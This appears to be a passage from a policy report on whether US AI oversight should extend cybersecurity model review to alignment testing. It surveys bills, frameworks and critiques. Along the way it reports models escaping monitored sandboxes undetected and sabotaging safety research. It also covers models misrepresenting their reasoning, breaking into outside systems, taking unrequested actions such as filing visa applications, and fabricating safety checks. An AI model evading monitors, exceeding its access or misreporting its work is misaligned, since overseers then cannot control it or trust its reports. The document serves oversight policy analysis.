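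Their position has a practical advantage. If the controls hold whatever the model is trying to do, a cyber agency could reduce the danger without learning a new subject. AISI partly agrees, saying that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how models behave. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a related point about evidence. He dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within a year, because Amodei hadn't explained how this would work or how the swarm would escape the police.

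AISI's December results both support and challenge this view. The researchers asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model identified only by the code name DERWENT. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. Good sandboxes therefore still help a great deal, but a company that has a weak one and monitors only actions is less protected than it was a year ago.

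Tait's argument also covers less than it seems to, because OpenAI's models did not need to copy themselves in July. They stayed on the company's own machines and reached Hugging Face over the network. A company can restrict that access, but agents are useful largely because they can use other systems, and Hartman acknowledges that controls will reduce capability and speed somewhat. A company under commercial pressure may loosen them, and somebody has to notice when it does. Johnson's own interviewees complained about the absence of federal oversight and of truly independent review. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that nobody can contain what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do.

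Containment helps least when an agent does harm with access it is supposed to have. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. Such an assistant has permission to edit the code, so it could ruin an experiment without leaving its sandbox. The study found no confirmed sabotage. In later tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 and was more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either, but AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

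## Should alignment oversight build on cybersecurity review or have its own charter?

By early December 2026, Congress was considering several serious AI bills, and the White House was still adding to its voluntary arrangements with AI companies. People who want the government to look for alignment failures can ask the agencies that already test models to do more, or ask Congress for a law that explicitly mentions them. Others think the government should do neither. The wording of each proposal matters because some that sound broad would not cover Model C, the hypothetical software tester that is bad at hacking and fabricates safety checks.

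### Asking the existing testers to do more

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, began with a narrow request. According to the Miami Herald, ARI urged the administration in May 2026 to screen new models for skill at cyberattacks and weapons development, and to withhold government contracts from companies whose models failed. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, at least an advisory role until Congress sets up a dedicated agency.

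Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also wanted to build on the existing centre, CAISSI. On October 13 they wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Jay Clayton, who is director of national intelligence and chairs the White House task force on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their concern about models "escaping sandboxes, bypassing safeguards, evading monitoring, and taking other unexpected actions". They asked for more money and expertise for CAISSI, and for the centre and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently for "serious national security risks".

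The senators' complaint was about what models tend to do, so a tester could reasonably take "national security risks" to include a model that escapes its sandbox. It would be harder to include false reports to a hospital supplier. Six days earlier, Cantwell had published her own framework, which was worded much more broadly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says the framework covers "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says it would make safety standards mandatory.

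One sentence in the introduction to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules, suggests how to fit alignment into a security charter. It lists "cyber offense, biological misuse, autonomy, alignment, and other threats to national security". The word "other" classes alignment as a national security threat, so a security agency would not need a new purpose to study it. Framing alignment this way, known as securitisation, has the usual drawback that security agencies would probably handle the work in secret. An agency would also need a firmer basis than one sentence in an introduction.

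The White House has meanwhile gone further without a statute. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could examine alignment as well as security, but the task force would have trouble punishing a company that missed the deadline.

### Writing loss of control into law

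Most proposals for a new law use the phrase "loss of control" rather than "alignment". *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes an earlier framework by a group of senators that covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats but not loss of control. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included loss of control in a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for approval. Reason (2025) reports that the department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss-of-control scenarios, threats to infrastructure and the erosion of economic competition. MeriTalk adds that loss of control would include a system behaving contrary to its instructions.

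*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that circulated in November, borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with each higher level requiring stronger safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, and review safeguards while the models were in development.

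The proposal would give reviewers much more access than they have now. But it limits the examiners to national security, so they would be unlikely to ask about Model C. They would check whether a model's safeguards match its hazard level and protect it from "theft and misuse", but a misaligned model can cause harm without being stolen or misused. Loss of control would therefore get serious attention only if the hazard levels described it in detail. The proposal's penalties for hiding known risks appear in a section about military and intelligence AI, so they may not apply to other products.

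In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "five central elements" in AI legislation, Parks (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could also block risky training, which would let officials act well before a model's release. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

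Anthropic has also proposed a bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That threshold would exclude trivial cases, but it could also exclude early warnings. For example, Anthropic's test model filed 20 visa applications that nobody had asked for, an incident that seems unlikely to meet the threshold.

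A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also outlaw systems with "precursor" traits, according to a November article in *Reason*. The ban would make some alignment tests unnecessary, because nobody could lawfully build the models that worry people most. But ordinary models would still misreport their work, and somebody would have to test for the listed traits.

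Three newer bills, compared by Hashim and colleagues, would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models even before internal use. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a company's models improve.

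The imaginary Model B, which is good at hacking and leaves its assigned task in 3% of runs, is a useful comparison for Model C.

| Proposal | Wording that matters | Would it reach Model B? | Would it reach Model C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell and Rounds's letter | Tests for "serious national security risks" | Probably | Probably not |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Hazard levels for loss of control, within national security | Probably | Probably not |
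| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Behaviour contrary to instructions | Yes | Arguably, if the law covers the model |
| Anthropic's bill | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake | Only if it could do that much harm | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | Government standards, and liability for unintended actions | Probably | Depends on the standards and on who is harmed |

Naming loss of control in a law would clearly help, but mainly with agents that do something dramatic. None of these proposals is certain to cover a model that is poor at hacking but lies about its work.

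### The case against expanding at all

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that leading companies were trying to get rules that would serve their own interests. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute article, explains how this could happen even if the companies sincerely worry about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford expensive tests before a release, but a start-up may not be able to, so approval rules can protect the largest companies from competition.

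The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the other groups that want the rules. In September, ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders with more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government standards because they did not trust AI companies to write their own. Congress could exempt small developers to reduce the cost, which would help competition. But Model C might well come from a small developer, so the exemption would leave the same gap as the cyber threshold.

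Lyons's second argument applies even more strongly to alignment than to hacking. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are bounded and testers can measure them, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developer can't predict all its failures. A government certificate would therefore give people a false sense of security. This is a good argument against declaring a model safe, especially now that models often identify a situation as a possible test, but a weaker one against testing at all. A reviewer can report that a model strayed from its assigned task in three runs out of 100 without guaranteeing how it will behave on the next one.

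Lyons would rely on companies' own incentives and on lawsuits. Events since he wrote in May have given some support to both sides. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins though no law required it to. But OpenAI let its test continue after a warning, and a victim that hasn't noticed a break-in can't sue over it.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government that controls AI releases can demand almost anything in return for approval. China began registering algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public chatbots in 2023. Its regulators later began withholding approval until satisfied with a model's ideology. Loesel imagines an American reviewer who first asks for safeguards against cyberattacks and later asks why a model disagrees with federal policy.

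Loesel, who works at the free-market James Madison Institute, agrees with the foothold thesis that narrow review will grow. But in his Chinese example, review expanded towards political control rather than tests for deception. American security programmes have also expanded more easily to new enemies than to accidents. A review could therefore grow as he fears without covering alignment.

His concern is more serious because the current system is vague. The Foundation for American Innovation post on de facto licensing adds that the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president with that much influence over the testers could reward a friendly company or delay one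 that criticized him, even if the tests didn't measure political loyalty.

A charter can reduce this risk by describing conduct instead of using the word "alignment", which Lutnick used in June to mean agreement with American interests. A reviewer doesn't need a view on an agent's politics to check whether it made an unauthorised payment. As a similar precaution, the November framework expressly keeps examiners out of "content moderation or business decisions". Tests of honesty need more care because a question about a recent election may start an argument, unlike one about a server log, which has a checkable answer.

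*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a reply to Cantwell from the free-market Cato Institute, argues that a national framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws and so prevents a costly patchwork. ARI's coalition instead wants a national minimum that states can exceed.

### Making society harder to hurt

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set different priorities in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

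Resilience doesn't depend on guessing a model's goals. A well-defended company is harder to break into, whether a criminal sent the agent or the agent acted on its own. The first part of Executive Order 14409, on hardening computer networks, already provides some of this resilience. Resilience can even help with Model C, which invents safety checks in one job out of 20. If the hospital supplier audited 59 randomly chosen jobs, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented check, even if no government had tested the model.

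But the supplier has to know that an audit is worth paying for, and public test results are one way to find out. Resilience also helps less with harm inside an AI company, where a model could spoil safety research long before the public had anything to defend against. Resilience seems better suited to complementing model testing than to replacing it.

### Does it help to start narrow?

Supporters of starting with cybersecurity argue that a small, successful programme builds the staff and trust that a larger one needs. The American experience so far gives this argument little support. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Congressman Khanna (2026) asked about reports that the White House had abruptly removed two of the testing centre's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls. He also cited the missing page on company agreements and the block on publishing model assessments. In October,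 Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that the government needed to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

The centre with the broader remit lost leaders and its public voice in the same months that the security agencies were setting up the narrower cyber review. This is close to what "crowding out" means in the lock-in thesis. The cause may have been rivalry between offices more than the narrow charter. Either way, setting up a programme doesn't ensure that it will build up staff, and people won't trust testers if they never see the results.

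The lock-in thesis is less accurate about public demand, which has grown rather than faded. ARI requested cyber and weapons screening in May, then demanded binding standards in September, a month after the White House finished its framework. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its founders, who named "loss of control over advanced systems" separately from misuse and national security.

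Break-ins seem to have created much of this demand. The caucus cited the Hugging Face break-in, and so did the sponsors of a bipartisan bill to let Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects the new proposals to fears that developers were losing control of their models. So cyber incidents led politicians to broader concerns, but the cyber review had little to do with that shift.

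But it is too early to dismiss crowding out. The summer's breakouts would have raised demand under almost any arrangement, and a secret programme cannot publicise any successes. A fairer test would come after a quiet year in which officials could say that their reviews were working. Bills are also much easier to introduce than to pass, and 26 members are only 6% of the House.

A narrow law could do more lasting damage if it overrode state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two months later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting state officials intervene when a model was at risk of "going rogue" and placing independent monitors inside companies, according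 to a Politico account quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026). If Congress passed a law about hacking that also cancelled state rules on AI safety, it could stop California from covering alignment and leave it uncovered nationally. None of the three newest bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Existing testers could begin sooner, since they already have models to examine and need only the companies' agreement. The two approaches also overlap, because the Act would give much of the work to CAISI. Its supporters want a new charter but not necessarily a new agency. The better plan is probably to add behaviour tests to CAISI's agreements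 now and to seek a law that makes them last.

### Would alignment tests weaken the cyber work?

Cyber reviewers could fairly object that they are already busy. Hashim and colleagues report that in December the NSA urged immediate upgrades to cryptography after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. If reviewers had to cover alignment too, without extra staff, they would have less time for that work.

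The extra cost need not be large. In a month, six people could read enough logs to look for a fault that appears in 0.1% of runs, so they could keep up if the government received one new model a month. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year, plus the cost of computers and the people who write the test scenarios. Studying an agent over many weeks would cost much more.

During a serious cyberattack, a manager in charge of both cybersecurity and alignment would sensibly move everyone to the attack, and might never move them all back. Log reading would be the alignment work least affected, because the hacking tests benefit from it too. Tests of whether models are honest in ordinary office work do little for cyber defence, so a separate team should probably run them, with access to the same models and secure computers.

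### Ways to keep a remit open

Drafters can name the risks that reviewers must cover, require officials to revisit the charter, or set money aside. Each measure addresses a different cause of narrow oversight.

Listing the covered risks in a statute helps most in court, where agencies can no longer count on judges to defer to their reading of the law. It also makes a duty hard to deny. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already has risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence and weapons, so a federal list with the same headings would be familiar to the company. But a judge may treat a risk missing from the list as deliberately excluded, which could have happened to alignment if Romney and Reed's list had become law.

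A drafter could reduce the danger by adding an open-ended item. For example, a clause might tell the centre to test for "skill at cyberattack, significant actions that nobody instructed, false reports to human supervisors, and similar risks that the centre identifies after public notice". The middle two items don't involve hacking, so a court would have trouble limiting "similar risks" to cyberattacks. The clause would still miss Model C if only models skilled at hacking qualified for review. The law would need another trigger for review, such as a model's use in hospitals or a pattern of customer complaints.

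Review clauses are useful when nobody knows which risks to list. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary would send Congress a recommended plan for federal oversight every year. Congress can ignore a report, so a stronger clause would require the agency to decide by a set date whether to add a risk, and to publish its decision and reasons. An expiry date would put more pressure on Congress, but the oversight could lapse, as the chemical plant programme did.

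Of the three devices, only separate budgets can prevent the neglect of hard-to-measure goals that Biber describes. A budget line for behaviour tests would stop managers from spending that money on scoring models' hacking ability. Cantwell and Rounds asked for a bigger budget for CAISSI, but a general increase could all go to cyber work. However, an unfriendly Congress could easily find and cut a separate line. The money would be safer if the team running the behaviour tests also produced something the cyber reviewers wanted, such as a check on whether a model had held back in their tests.
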